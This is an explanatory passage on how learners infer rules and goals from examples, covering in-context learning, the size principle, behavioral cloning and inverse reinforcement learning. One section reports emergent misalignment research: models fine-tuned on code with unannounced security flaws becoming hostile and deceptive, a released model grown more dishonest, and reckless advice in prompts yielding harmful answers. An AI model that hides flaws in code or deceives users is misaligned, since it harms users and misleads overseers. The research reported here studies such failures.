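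Those marks are sometimes wrong, so Hwang and colleagues chose a penalty over deleting the numbers marked irrelevant. The demonstrations can outweigh a penalty, but they can't restore a deleted number. Deletion beat the version without marks when the marks were perfect, but it did poorly with GPT-4o's marks.

The researchers simulated people who, for each of five features, wanted more of it, wanted less of it or didn't care. Excluding the person who doesn't care about any feature, that makes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 sets of preferences. The models had to predict which of two paths a given person would prefer. A model that received the instructions but no marks needed about 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as one that received marks.

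A demonstration can also help clarify an ambiguous instruction. If someone says only "Stay away", a second language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest one. A detour around the table suggests "Stay away from the table". On six simple preferences, the model's suggestions included the right instruction 76 percent of the time. With vague instructions, 53 percent of the numbers marked as relevant were actually relevant. Clarification raised this to 71 percent, compared with 79 percent for instructions that were clear from the start.

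Hwang and colleagues also tested the trained models on 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave by guiding a real arm. With GPT-4o's marks, the shortfall between the chosen paths and the best available path was 45 percent smaller than without them. The scene was tidy and had three things to avoid or approach, and how well this works in other scenes is an open question.

### Sentiment or punctuation

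Examples in a prompt raise the same problem for language models. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), Si, Friedman and colleagues gave GPT-3, a 2020 language model, 16 labeled reviews. In one version, all the reviews labeled 1 were positive movie reviews and all those labeled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the labels could stand for either the opinion or the subject. The model's label for a positive restaurant review then showed which rule it had adopted.

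The researchers similarly paired toxicity with the religion, race or gender that a comment mentioned, and whether one sentence follows from another with the kind of text the sentences came from. A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions favored sentiment over every alternative, and generally favored the usual task on the sentence pairs too. The original version often didn't. When logic and the kind of text pointed to different answers, the original version's answers matched the logic in only 12 percent of test cases, compared with 66 percent for the instruction-trained version. Neither version clearly favored either feature in the toxicity task.

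Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models toward the less obvious rule. This table shows how often the instruction-trained version followed the intended feature when sentiment conflicted with it.

| Intended feature | Ambiguous examples only | Half the examples made clear | Meaningful label words | Instruction | Explanation with each example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| movie or restaurant | 8% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 74% |
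| length | 1% | 24% | 72% | 19% | 57% |
| words in capitals | 2% | 44% | 13% | 38% | 44% |
| final punctuation | 1% | 2% | 3% | 15% | 50% |

Getting the model to label by subject instead of sentiment was easy. When the aim was to get it to label by punctuation, eight examples in which sentiment gave the wrong label made almost no difference, although even one would be enough for a learner that seriously considered both rules and trusted the labels. Adding an explanation to every example only brought the model to an even split between the two rules. Si and colleagues suspect that features that have little to do with meaning are harder for models to recognize. If so, the model was like an assistant whose list of possible rules doesn't include the worker's.

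People have such biases too. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) presents AmbiBench, a test that uses sentences with two features, either of which could explain a label of X or Y. The pairs are a human or animal subject and an indoor or outdoor location; mention of a religious leader and the gender of a pronoun; and use of a proper noun and use of negation. After two examples that fit both features, people had to guess and were right about half the time, except on negation, where they were right every time, apparently because a "not" stands out to people. The models did not share this bias. When an instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks, and the best models came close.

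Further examples can also resolve the ambiguity. If the two features vary independently, each example after the first has an even chance of separating them, so the chance that both rules still fit after five examples is 1 in 16. Over a series of 20 examples, the best instruction-trained model did better than the human participants, who may have become tired or distracted, but worse than an ideal learner.

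The original GPT-3 was much weaker, but it matched the best model after Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned it on only 272 ambiguous sets of examples. These sets covered four of the features, and the model was tested on the other two. Fine-tuning on similar sets in which only one feature varied brought no improvement. The model seems to have learned to look for the feature that separates the labels, which it could practice only when more than one feature could explain them.

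These GPT-3 models are long out of date, and newer models may not share their particular weaknesses, but the choice of examples still matters. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested two Qwen models, with 30 billion and 235 billion weights, on pairs such as a company and a person, without stating how the two were related. Examples that identified the relation led to more accurate answers than the same number of ambiguous ones, and the gap generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight. For instance, a company paired with a founder who still runs it could illustrate either "founder" or "chief executive", and eight such pairs would be as ambiguous as two.

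## How far the lesson of an example reaches

A learner can pick out the right feature and still apply the lesson to too many cases or too few. Suppose the assistant correctly works out that the worker files invoices by the supplier's location, and the suppliers so far were in Lima, Cusco and Arequipa. The rule could be "Peruvian suppliers", "South American suppliers" or "overseas suppliers". These rules use the same feature but differ in scope, the range of new cases they cover. Too narrow a rule will leave out a Brazilian invoice that the worker wanted to check, while too wide a rule will fill the folder with invoices that nobody needs to see.

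Every Peruvian supplier is also South American and overseas, so no number of Peruvian invoices can rule out the wider rules. But most people who found 20 invoices in the folder, all Peruvian, would start to suspect that the rule was about Peru.

### Counting the cases a rule covers

Whether that suspicion is reasonable depends on how the worker chose those invoices. Suppose the worker pulls three invoices at random from the Review folder and shows them to the assistant. All three are overseas PDFs for more than $1,000. If the rule is "overseas PDFs over $1,000", the folder contains only that kind of invoice, so the worker was certain to draw three of them. If the rule is "every overseas invoice", the folder contains four kinds. If these are equally common, the chance of drawing this kind three times is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64. The examples therefore favor the narrow rule by 64 to 1.

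Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, call this the size principle. It belongs to a theory of generalization that Tenenbaum had been developing since the 1990s. For a rule $h$ and a set $X$ of $n$ examples drawn at random from the cases it covers, the likelihood is

$$P(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right)^n$$

if all the examples fit the rule, and zero otherwise. With large categories, even two examples can be strong evidence. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* imagines a teacher who looks up which animals produce a substance called leptine and picks two from the list at random, a dog and a wolf. If the list consists of 36 species of canine, the probability of picking these two in that order is 1/36 × 1/35. If it consists of 5,000 species of mammal, the probability is 1/5,000 × 1/4,999. The two examples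 favor canines by almost 20,000 to 1.

Suppose instead that the assistant watches the worker handle the next three invoices to arrive. All three happen to be large overseas PDFs, and the worker puts them in Review. The worker's rule didn't affect what the suppliers sent, so these invoices were equally likely to arrive and end up in Review under either rule, a ratio of 1 to 1.

This table shows the difference for the seven rules the assistant considered at the start, assuming they are the only candidates and were equally plausible beforehand.

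| Rule: put in Review... | Kinds covered, of 8 | Probability if drawn from the folder | Probability if next to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| overseas PDFs over $1,000 | 1 | 85% | 14% |
| overseas invoices over $1,000 | 2 | 11% | 14% |
| every overseas invoice | 4 | 1.3% | 14% |
| every invoice over $1,000 | 4 | 1.3% | 14% |
| every PDF | 4 | 1.3% | 14% |
| anything overseas or over $1,000 | 6 | 0.4% | 14% |
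| every invoice | 8 | 0.2% | 14% |

The probabilities of the rules that cover a domestic PDF for $5,000 add up to a 3 percent chance that it belongs in Review in the first case and 57 percent in the second.

Counting kinds of invoice works only if the kinds are equally common. If nine out of ten overseas invoices are large PDFs, the ratio between the narrow rule and "every overseas invoice" falls from 64:1 to about 1.4:1.

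The prior still matters. An assistant that initially found "every overseas invoice" a hundred times as plausible as the narrow rule would still prefer it after three examples, by odds of 100 to 64. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that without such preferences, the most probable rule would always be the one that covers only the examples seen.

The size principle lets a learner draw conclusions from what is missing. *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* explains that a child who never hears a construction can take its absence as a sign that it is ungrammatical, if the child treats what people say as a sample of what the language allows. A learner who only sorts sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical, without assuming anything about where they come from, learns nothing from a sentence that never comes up.

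### One Dalmatian or three

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the size principle with invented words. They showed 22 students a photo of a Dalmatian, called it a "fep", and asked them to pick out the other feps from 24 photos. The students also did the task with vegetables and vehicles, and the percentages here are averages over all three. After one example, the students chose other items of the same general kind, such as other breeds of dog, 76 percent of the time. The figure was 16 percent after three closely matched examples, such as three Dalmatians, and 91 percent after three more varied ones, such as dogs of different breeds.

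If "fep" meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence for all three examples to be Dalmatians, even though the second and third didn't rule out any meaning that the first had left open. Xu and Tenenbaum report that children aged three and four were also sensitive to such coincidences in a similar experiment with toys.

Spencer and colleagues doubted this explanation. They showed the examples one at a time instead of side by side, and found that three Dalmatians then led to slightly wider generalization than one. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 experiments with 50 participants each to find out why. Showing the pictures one at a time made no reliable difference. Participants generalized more narrowly from three examples than from one whenever the one-example tasks came first, but not when the three-example tasks came first. Those who had already seen three Dalmatians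 probably still had them in mind when they later saw one.

Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, accepts that three examples narrow the meaning but disputes that learners compare probabilities. In Caplan's model, a learner builds one provisional meaning from an object's features and adjusts it only when later examples fit it badly. The model reproduces the narrowing without comparing every possible meaning. Caplan also reanalysed the 2018 data and found that timing has an effect separate from the number of examples. Bayes' rule may therefore describe learners' conclusions without describing how they reach them.

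### Who picked the examples

A better test of the size principle keeps the examples the same and changes how they are chosen. Xu and Tenenbaum describe such an experiment with computer-drawn objects. In one condition, the experimenter pointed to three very similar objects and called each one a fep. In the other, the experimenter named only the first, asked the child to find two more and promised a sticker for getting both right. To be safe, the children chose objects that looked almost the same as the first, and the experimenter confirmed that these were feps.

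Both groups ended up with three similar objects called feps. Those who had watched the experimenter choose took the word to cover only that narrow type, while those who had chosen for themselves applied it more widely. This makes sense, because the second group had picked similar objects out of caution, so the similarity was no evidence of what the word covered. Adults showed the same pattern.

The original study had only 14 adults and 24 children. In *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, Lewis and Frank repeated it five times, four times online and once in person. All five results went in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. Combining them with the original data gave an effect of 0.53 standard deviations, about a third of the original estimate for adults. People seem to take account of how examples were chosen, but less consistently than the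 first study suggested.

An office assistant could ask whether its examples were drawn from the folder or are just the morning's mail. A teacher's deliberately chosen examples fit neither description, since a good teacher would avoid using three Dalmatians to explain "dog".

### Lessons from insecure code

Language models sometimes draw much wider lessons from narrow examples than anyone intended. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered by accident and reported in 2025. They fine-tuned models on examples that answered programming requests with code that contained security flaws. Afterwards, the models also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would do if they ruled the world.

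*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an item from the training set in which the user wants a program that fetches alerts from a web address. The answer gives code that is supposed to accept only the company's own addresses, but doesn't mention that a missing backslash before a dot means the code would also accept an attacker's site called evil-mycompany.com.

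*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o and found more misaligned behavior on all six of its tests. The increase was 23 percentage points on a test of deception, 20 on a test of repeating common falsehoods, and 13 on a general test of alignment. An earlier study it cites found no such effect in Qwen3-32B, and models that started out better aligned tended to worsen more.

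Betley and colleagues also trained models on insecure code that the user had requested, for example to teach a class on security. In one such item, quoted in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the user wants to test a security scanner and asks for "detectable security flaws". These models did not become broadly misaligned, although *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that they wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on insecure code the user had not requested. In that paper's method, inoculation prompting, the training prompts similarly ask for an unwanted behavior so that the model is less likely to show it later.

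The control doesn't remove the problem completely. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on requested insecure code written by Claude, another company's model, gave misaligned answers to 0.6 percent of ordinary questions, but to 7.3 percent when the prompt evoked the educational setting. When GPT-4.1 was trained on answers it had written itself, the rate in the educational setting was only 0.05 percent.

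The fact that all the training examples were about code doesn't count against the rule "behave badly everywhere". Fine-tuning usually trains a model to predict only the answers, as in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, and not the users' requests. If the model also had to predict the requests, the size principle would favor a narrower rule, because it would be a huge coincidence for the broad rule to produce only examples about code. But a model that hides flaws only in code and one that behaves badly everywhere could predict the answers equally well, so which one results depends on which is easier for training to produce. According to work by Soligo and colleagues that Li and colleagues cite, broad misalignment is easier to produce than the narrow kind.

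### Old names for birds

The unintended lesson can be harmless. In *Weird Generalization* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for birds. According to the summary in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), the model took on the persona of someone living in the 19th century, even on subjects far from birds.

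The rules "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone in the 19th century would" both fit the training answers. The second covers far more cases, but a language model could plausibly learn it. Much of the text that uses those names seriously comes from that period, so a model trained on it would likely associate the names with the other things people wrote then.

### Continue or consult

Examples in a prompt can have similarly broad effects, and their role is easier to change while keeping the text fixed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked it one of 64 other questions. The advice appeared either as answers to earlier questions, with a space for the model to answer the next one, or as excerpts from documents to consult.

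With the documents, fewer than 1 percent of answers were misaligned. With the demonstrations, the rate was 30 percentage points higher for financial advice and 32 points higher for sports. One question was about feeling isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, Gemini recommended cutting off social support and adapting by "sink-or-swim", whereas after the documents it suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

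Some of the 64 questions were themselves about money or physical risk, so Liu and colleagues also looked at 35 that had no such connection. The gap was about as large.

They then varied the prompt to see which part of it mattered, using the financial advice:

| How the prompt presented the advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| documents | 0% |
| documents, with an instruction to continue in the same style | 68% |
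| log of an assistant's answers | 4% |
| log of an assistant's answers, with the same instruction | 52% |

Question-and-answer formatting had no effect when the prompt labeled the answers as bad examples, and the instruction to continue had no effect when the documents contained safe advice. So broad misalignment required both harmful advice and a cue to continue in the same way.

When told to continue, Grok 4.1 often followed advice that appeared as an assistant's earlier answers, but almost never followed the same advice when it appeared as the output of a software tool. Gemini followed both. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap between demonstrations and documents, so these results describe a weakness of only some language models.

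### What sort of speaker would write this?

One explanation for these results is that the model infers what sort of speaker would produce the examples and then answers as that speaker would. Li and colleagues attribute versions of this idea to several groups, including researchers at Anthropic who call theirs the persona selection model.

The explanation is much like the one for the Review folder, except that the hypotheses are about speakers instead of rules. Suppose a helpful programmer leaves an unannounced security flaw in one answer out of 100, and a malicious one does so in half of their answers. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds that the speaker is malicious by 50. If the user has asked for the flaws, both speakers would include them, so the odds stay the same. This would explain why the classroom request makes such a difference. The bird names fit this explanation too, since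 a speaker from the 19th century would use them. In the experiment with Gemini, a previous answer is evidence about the speaker whose next answer the model has to write, whereas anyone could have written a document.

Liu and colleagues caution that their results have a simpler explanation. A model that follows instructions and has to continue a text will give harmful answers after harmful text and safe ones after safe text, whether or not it forms any idea of a speaker.

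For fine-tuning, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes that training on narrow data erodes the model's earlier safety training. This could explain why better-aligned models deteriorated more, since they had more alignment to lose. It might also explain the classroom control, because a model with safety training may already be willing to write flawed code for a class, so fine-tuning would change it less. But it can't explain the bird names result, because losing safety training wouldn't make a model respond as if it were in the 19th century.

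Li and colleagues reject the idea of a general "evil persona". They used the model's internal activations before fine-tuning to measure how close 822 prompts were to the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73. That figure comes from the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest, but the correlation also appeared in many other layers. When they simply told models to be evil, evilness had no consistent relation with distance.

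The format of the examples mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. If the model had only inferred a malicious speaker from the content, the format should have made little difference.

This is good evidence against the idea that a model becomes equally evil on every prompt. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the model infers a speaker, because a model could do that and still apply the inference mainly to prompts like those it was trained on. Closeness may also explain why the models trained on insecure code that users had requested misbehaved more when a prompt resembled the educational setting. But closeness only predicts where a lesson will appear, and doesn't explain why training on flawed code should lead to hostile opinions,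 or training on old bird names to old-fashioned ones.

A good theory should predict such side effects before training. To test this, Ye and colleagues used automated searches to collect training sets that look ordinary but change a model's behavior in unexpected ways. They found 6,575 such sets, most with only about 150 examples. Machine-learning researchers read a sample of 64 sets and tried to predict a behavior that each would produce. They were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A leading language model was right 86 percent of the time.

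The problem also arises outside experiments. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that training data about business skills made one of its released models, Claude Opus 4.7, more dishonest. Anthropic took this into account when training the next version.

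## Copying the actions or inferring the goal

A waiter carries a tray from the kitchen to table six. The straight route takes 10 seconds, but a cleaner has just mopped the middle of the room, so the waiter goes around by the window, which takes 14. A robot watches and takes over the next day, when the floor is dry.

If the robot copied the waiter's movements, it goes around by the window again, although nothing is in the way. If it learned only the result, a tray on table six, it takes the quickest route, straight across. It also goes straight across if it adopted the waiter's goal, which was to deliver the tray quickly without stepping on a wet floor.

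| What the robot learned | Middle dry | Middle wet again | Middle dry, spill by the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| the movements | by the window | by the window | by the window, through the spill |
| the result | straight | straight, through the wet patch | straight |
| the goal | straight | by the window | straight |

Nobody could tell from the robot's behavior on a dry floor whether it had learned the result or the goal, or from its behavior on a wet floor whether it had learned the movements or the goal. Experiments on what children and apes copy rely on similar changes to the situation.

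The distinction between result and goal depends on how fully one describes the result. If the result includes "nobody slipped", a robot that reproduces it has to avoid the wet patch too. But people often cross a wet floor without slipping, so a robot that sees only a delivered tray and an upright waiter can't tell that staying upright mattered.

### Predicting the next action

Behavioral cloning, which produced the car that learned to brake when its brake light was on, is the usual way to build a system that copies actions. Training adjusts a policy $\pi_\theta$ to make the demonstrator's recorded actions as probable as possible, which means minimizing

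$$-\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$$

where $o_i$ is what the demonstrator saw and $a_i$ is what they did. A recorded action that the policy considered 90 percent likely adds 0.11 to the sum, and one it considered 10 percent likely adds 2.3. The sum contains no term for the purpose of an action, so the engineers don't need to specify a goal or describe how the environment works. This simplicity has practical value: the survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that human demonstrations have solved tasks on which competing trial-and-error methods failed.

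The weakness appears when the system starts to act. The waiter never got stuck behind a chair, so the recordings don't show how to get out from behind one. If a small error takes the robot there, the system has to predict an action for a situation unlike any in its data, which makes another error more likely.

Suppose the robot errs on 1 percent of steps while it is on the demonstrated path and never returns to the path after an error. On average, it spends about half a step off the path in a 10-step task and about 37 steps in a 100-step task. Making the task 10 times as long therefore increases the time off the path about 70 times.

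According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), the loss grows at most with the square of the task's length when the set of possible actions is fixed. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the loss can grow exponentially when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, even if the machine is stable. It also finds that demonstrations covering a wide enough range of situations prevent this exponential growth. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the standard way to collect such data, DAgger, which repeatedly gathers the expert's answers for situations the robot reached and retrains the robot on them.

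Large robot models can repeat the actions in their demonstrations even when the scene or instruction changes. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that take camera images and a written instruction and succeed more than 90 percent of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. LIBERO's test scenes are almost identical to its training scenes. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing that a robot was supposed to pick up, the robot reached for the usual spot and grasped the air. When they moved objects, robots reached for the old positions. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the robot still picked up the dressing.

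*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) similarly found that when the instruction named a different object, the models nearly always performed the original action on the original target. A model like this will also score well on a test that only rewords the instructions, because it can ignore them.

### Working back from the action

Inverse reinforcement learning gets from behavior to a reward function, and then to new behavior, in five steps:

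1. The engineers choose a set of candidate reward functions, for example all weighted sums of a few features such as time taken and contact with water.
2. For each candidate, the system works out the value of every available action. This is the total reward to expect after taking that action and then continuing as well as possible.
3. A model of the demonstrator turns these values into probabilities of actions.
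4. The system favors the reward functions under which the demonstrated actions were most probable, taking its prior into account.
5. In a new situation, it plans the best actions for the reward function it inferred.

For step 3, many methods assume a noisily rational demonstrator, who usually takes the better action and errs more often when the options are close in value. The formula, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give in an equivalent form, is

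$$P(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{T}\right)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $T$ is the noise parameter. The demonstrator almost always takes the best action when $T$ is close to zero and chooses almost at random when $T$ is very large.

Suppose the robot considers three goals for the waiter. All three cost one point per second. "Keep off wet floors" also costs 8 points for crossing a wet patch, and "pass the window" earns 8 points for going that way, perhaps because the waiter likes the view. With $T = 4$, the formula gives these probabilities:

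| Goal | Value of going straight (wet) | Value of the detour (wet) | Chance of the detour, floor wet | Chance of the detour, floor dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just be quick | −10 | −14 | 27% | 27% |
| keep off wet floors | −18 | −14 | 73% | 27% |
| pass the window | −10 | −6 | 73% | 73% |

For example, the exponentials for "keep off wet floors" are $e^{-14/4} = 0.030$ for the detour and $e^{-18/4} = 0.011$ for going straight, so the probability of the detour is 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.011) = 73 percent.

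If the three goals start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives "just be quick" a probability of 16 percent after one detour around the wet patch and 2 percent after three. After three detours, the other two goals are at 49 percent each. More detours on wet days would never show which of those two the waiter has, because the detour is equally probable under both. But if the waiter goes straight across on a dry day, "keep off wet floors" becomes 2.7 times as probable as "pass the window".

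The noise parameter determines how much each trip counts. With $T = 4$, one detour favors "keep off wet floors" over "just be quick" by 2.7 to 1. With $T = 1$, the ratio is 55 to 1, because a careful waiter who only wanted to be quick would hardly ever take the long way around.

Step 2 makes this method more demanding than cloning. The system needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, and it has to plan again each time it revises its estimate of the reward. But it can plan a route through a restaurant where nobody has given a demonstration.

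### Many goals behind one behavior

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell considered a demonstrator who always acts optimally. They found that the demonstrator's behavior is usually optimal under many different reward functions, a problem they called degeneracy.

The extreme case is a constant reward. If the waiter earns the same amount every second whatever happens, all behavior is equally good, so both the detour and walking in circles are optimal. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers often use this example to show that the problem has no unique answer.

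Less trivial rewards are also impossible to tell apart. An optimal waiter will take the four-second detour whether the penalty for crossing the wet patch is 5 points or 800. Ng and Russell suggested picking a reward function under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out the constant reward, but the engineers are adding that preference themselves.

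A demonstrator who sometimes errs can reveal more than one who always acts optimally. With $T = 4$, the waiter takes the detour 56 percent of the time if the penalty for crossing the wet patch is 5 points, 73 percent if it is 8 and 98 percent if it is 20, so the frequency over many trips shows how much the waiter minds crossing. Under a constant reward, the waiter would take each route half the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that the behavior of a noisily rational demonstrator leaves fewer possible rewards than optimal behavior does, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of the noise.

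Some of the remaining ambiguity doesn't matter, because all the rewards that fit lead to the same behavior. This table gives some ways in which an inferred reward might differ from the true one:

| Difference from the true reward | Same environment | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|
| all scores are twice as large | harmless | harmless |
| a bonus for entering the hallway, and a matching penalty for leaving it | harmless | harmless if the robot is as patient as the waiter |
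| a wrong score for something that can't happen here, such as falling down stairs | harmless | matters if the new restaurant has stairs |
| the wet patch costs 5 points instead of 800, with an optimal waiter | harmless | matters if the detour takes 30 seconds longer |
| points divided differently among the chance outcomes of an action | harmless | matters if the chances change |

The hallway row is an example of potential shaping, which adds a term to the reward for moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$:

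$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

$\Phi$ can assign any number to each situation, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward that comes one step later. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 for the waiter and $\Phi$ is 100 in the hallway and zero elsewhere. Entering the hallway then earns 90 extra points, and leaving it one step later loses 100, which the waiter discounts to 90, so the two cancel. A less patient robot with $\gamma = 0.8$ discounts the loss to 80 and comes out 10 points ahead, enough to make a pointless trip through the hallway look worthwhile.

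*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the last row with a slippery floor divided into squares. Someone who tries to step right is equally likely to land on each of three squares, the one directly to the right and the two diagonal ones beside it. One reward function might give a point for each of these squares. Another might take away a point for the square directly to the right and give two points for each diagonal one. Both average one point, so they lead to the same behavior on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where people land where they aim, the first favors stepping right and the second favors stepping left.

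Skalse and Abate prove that something similar can happen after any change, however small, in how the environment responds to actions. For several standard models of the demonstrator, some reward function fits the original behavior perfectly but is as wrong as possible in the new environment. This is a worst-case result, though. A reward for landing diagonally is as odd as Goodman's "grue", and they point out that a learner that favors simple rewards may do much better if the true reward is simple.

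They also find that a wrong noise parameter does little harm, because it only rescales the inferred reward. Other errors in the model of the demonstrator, such as treating a habitual mistake as a choice, can distort the inferred goal.

### Demonstrations in several environments

Watching the waiter on a dry day distinguished two goals that lead to the same behavior on wet days. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a method in which the learner chooses the environment for each new demonstration. They tested it on small simulated problems with 20 situations and five actions, where a noisily rational expert gave 100 demonstrations.

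The researchers then placed each learner in 1,000 new environments with the same reward function. The table shows how far each learner fell short of the best possible score in the environment where it did worst. In one experiment the ten training environments differed from each other to a similar degree, and in the other some were near duplicates while others differed clearly from the rest.

| Learner | Demonstrations from | Shortfall, evenly varied | Shortfall, unevenly varied |
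|---|---|---|---|
| behavioral cloning | one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| reward inference | one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| copying designed for varied environments | several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| reward inference | all ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| reward inference | environments the learner chose | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With demonstrations from a single environment, inferring the reward led to worse results than copying. In the evenly varied experiment, variety made more difference than the choice between the two approaches, and even the copying method got most of the benefit. In the unevenly varied experiment, reward inference was clearly better than plain cloning only when the learner chose the environments.

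The comparison favors reward inference in some ways. The reward-inference learners could plan separately for each new environment, while the copying methods had to use one policy everywhere. The reward-inference learners also had the correct noise parameter, which nobody knows for a real person.

In a second experiment with mazes, the method often chose ones in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally valuable.

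### Naming the intent

The restaurant robot picked from a short list of goals that somebody had to supply. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to supply the goal. In its example, a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. Next time, the table holds molding clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. A robot that matches objects by appearance will pack the scrubber, and one that matches them by name will pack the toothbrush. The person wanted art supplies, so the robot should pack the clay.

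GIFT works in four steps:

1. The robot learns a reward function from the demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, using features such as the distance to each object.
2. GPT-4o compares paths that the person preferred with default paths in the same scenes, such as the shortest ones, and describes an intent that would explain the difference ("pack art supplies").
3. In a new scene, GPT-4o matches each object to a training object that serves the same purpose under that intent, or marks it as a distractor. It might match the clay to the paintbrush.
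4. The robot scores possible paths with the old reward function, treating the clay as if it were the paintbrush.

The researchers tested this on four simulated tasks: carrying a mug, sweeping things away from a spill, packing a backpack and storing objects in a drawer. They used just over 50 objects, with different ones for training and testing. Each method had to predict which of two paths a simulated person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by 20 percent on the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7 percent on the other two.

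The most informative comparison is with GPT-4o matching the objects without a stated intent, because GIFT uses the same language model. Without the intent, GPT-4o more often misclassified relevant objects as distractors, so the demonstrations contributed something beyond the model's general knowledge. In a test with a real robot arm, GIFT also favored packing the clay and storing an iPhone with the valuables.

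However, some of GIFT's breadth comes from its prompt, which tells GPT-4o to describe categories and avoid naming particular objects. This helps if the person wants art supplies, but someone who wanted only paintbrushes would also get clay in the bag. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the model can describe intents at unpredictable levels of generality, and that GIFT doesn't yet abstain when it is uncertain.

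They also describe how a robot could misread a demonstration. After seeing someone keep a coffee cup away from a laptop, it might learn to avoid laptops, when the person wanted to keep liquids away from anything that water could damage. The robot would then take unnecessary detours around laptops when carrying an empty box, and would carry coffee over a phone.

### Hidden reasons and wrong goals

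The case for learning from goals rather than copying actions is strongest when the task changes and the learner has the right goal. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to control a robot arm by trial and error, with no demonstrations and a reward only for completing the task. Given a new task in a familiar scene, it succeeded 57.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.75 percent for π0.5, a leading robot model that had learned from demonstrations. On the original LIBERO tasks, however, π0.5 did better, succeeding more than 90 percent of the time compared with 74.4 percent.

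Tang and colleagues' model got its goal from a written instruction, and a simulator checked whether it had succeeded. The experiment therefore shows how useful it is to have the right goal, but not that a robot can infer one from demonstrations.

A robot that infers the wrong goal may pursue it competently. A planner searches for the actions with the highest inferred reward, so a good planner is likely to find any actions whose inferred reward is too high. A reward learned in one environment and used in another can also lead to much worse results than copying. In the unevenly varied experiment by Villin and colleagues, GAIL, another method that learns a reward from a single environment, had a shortfall of 96, almost five times that of plain cloning. They attribute the weakness of such methods to the parts of the reward that a single environment leaves undetermined.

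Suppose the waiter took the detour because of a loose tile under the wet patch. A robot that inferred "keep off wet floors" will walk onto the tile once the floor dries. A robot that copied the route will avoid it without having inferred the reason for the detour. The detour adds four seconds. If a fall is as bad as a 400-second delay, copying is worthwhile whenever the chance of such a hidden hazard is above 1 percent.

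Copying offers this protection only while the situation resembles the demonstration. If there is a spill by the window, the copied route leads through it. The robot could instead stop when things look unfamiliar. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) develops a learner that can decline to act, trained on demonstrations from one environment and unlabeled recordings from another. The paper gives guarantees that don't depend on how the environment changed.

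A robot that infers goals can also be cautious if it considers more than one. If it gives "avoid the loose tile" a probability of 5 percent, the expected delay from going straight is 0.05 × 400 = 20 seconds, so it will take the four-second detour even though it assigns most of the probability to the water. This works only if the tile is among the possibilities it considers, whereas copying the route protects a robot even from hazards that nobody has thought of.

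## What children and apes copy

Infants and apes can't explain what they took a demonstration to mean, so psychologists show them an odd or useless action, change the circumstances, and see who still copies it.

### Lighting a lamp with the forehead

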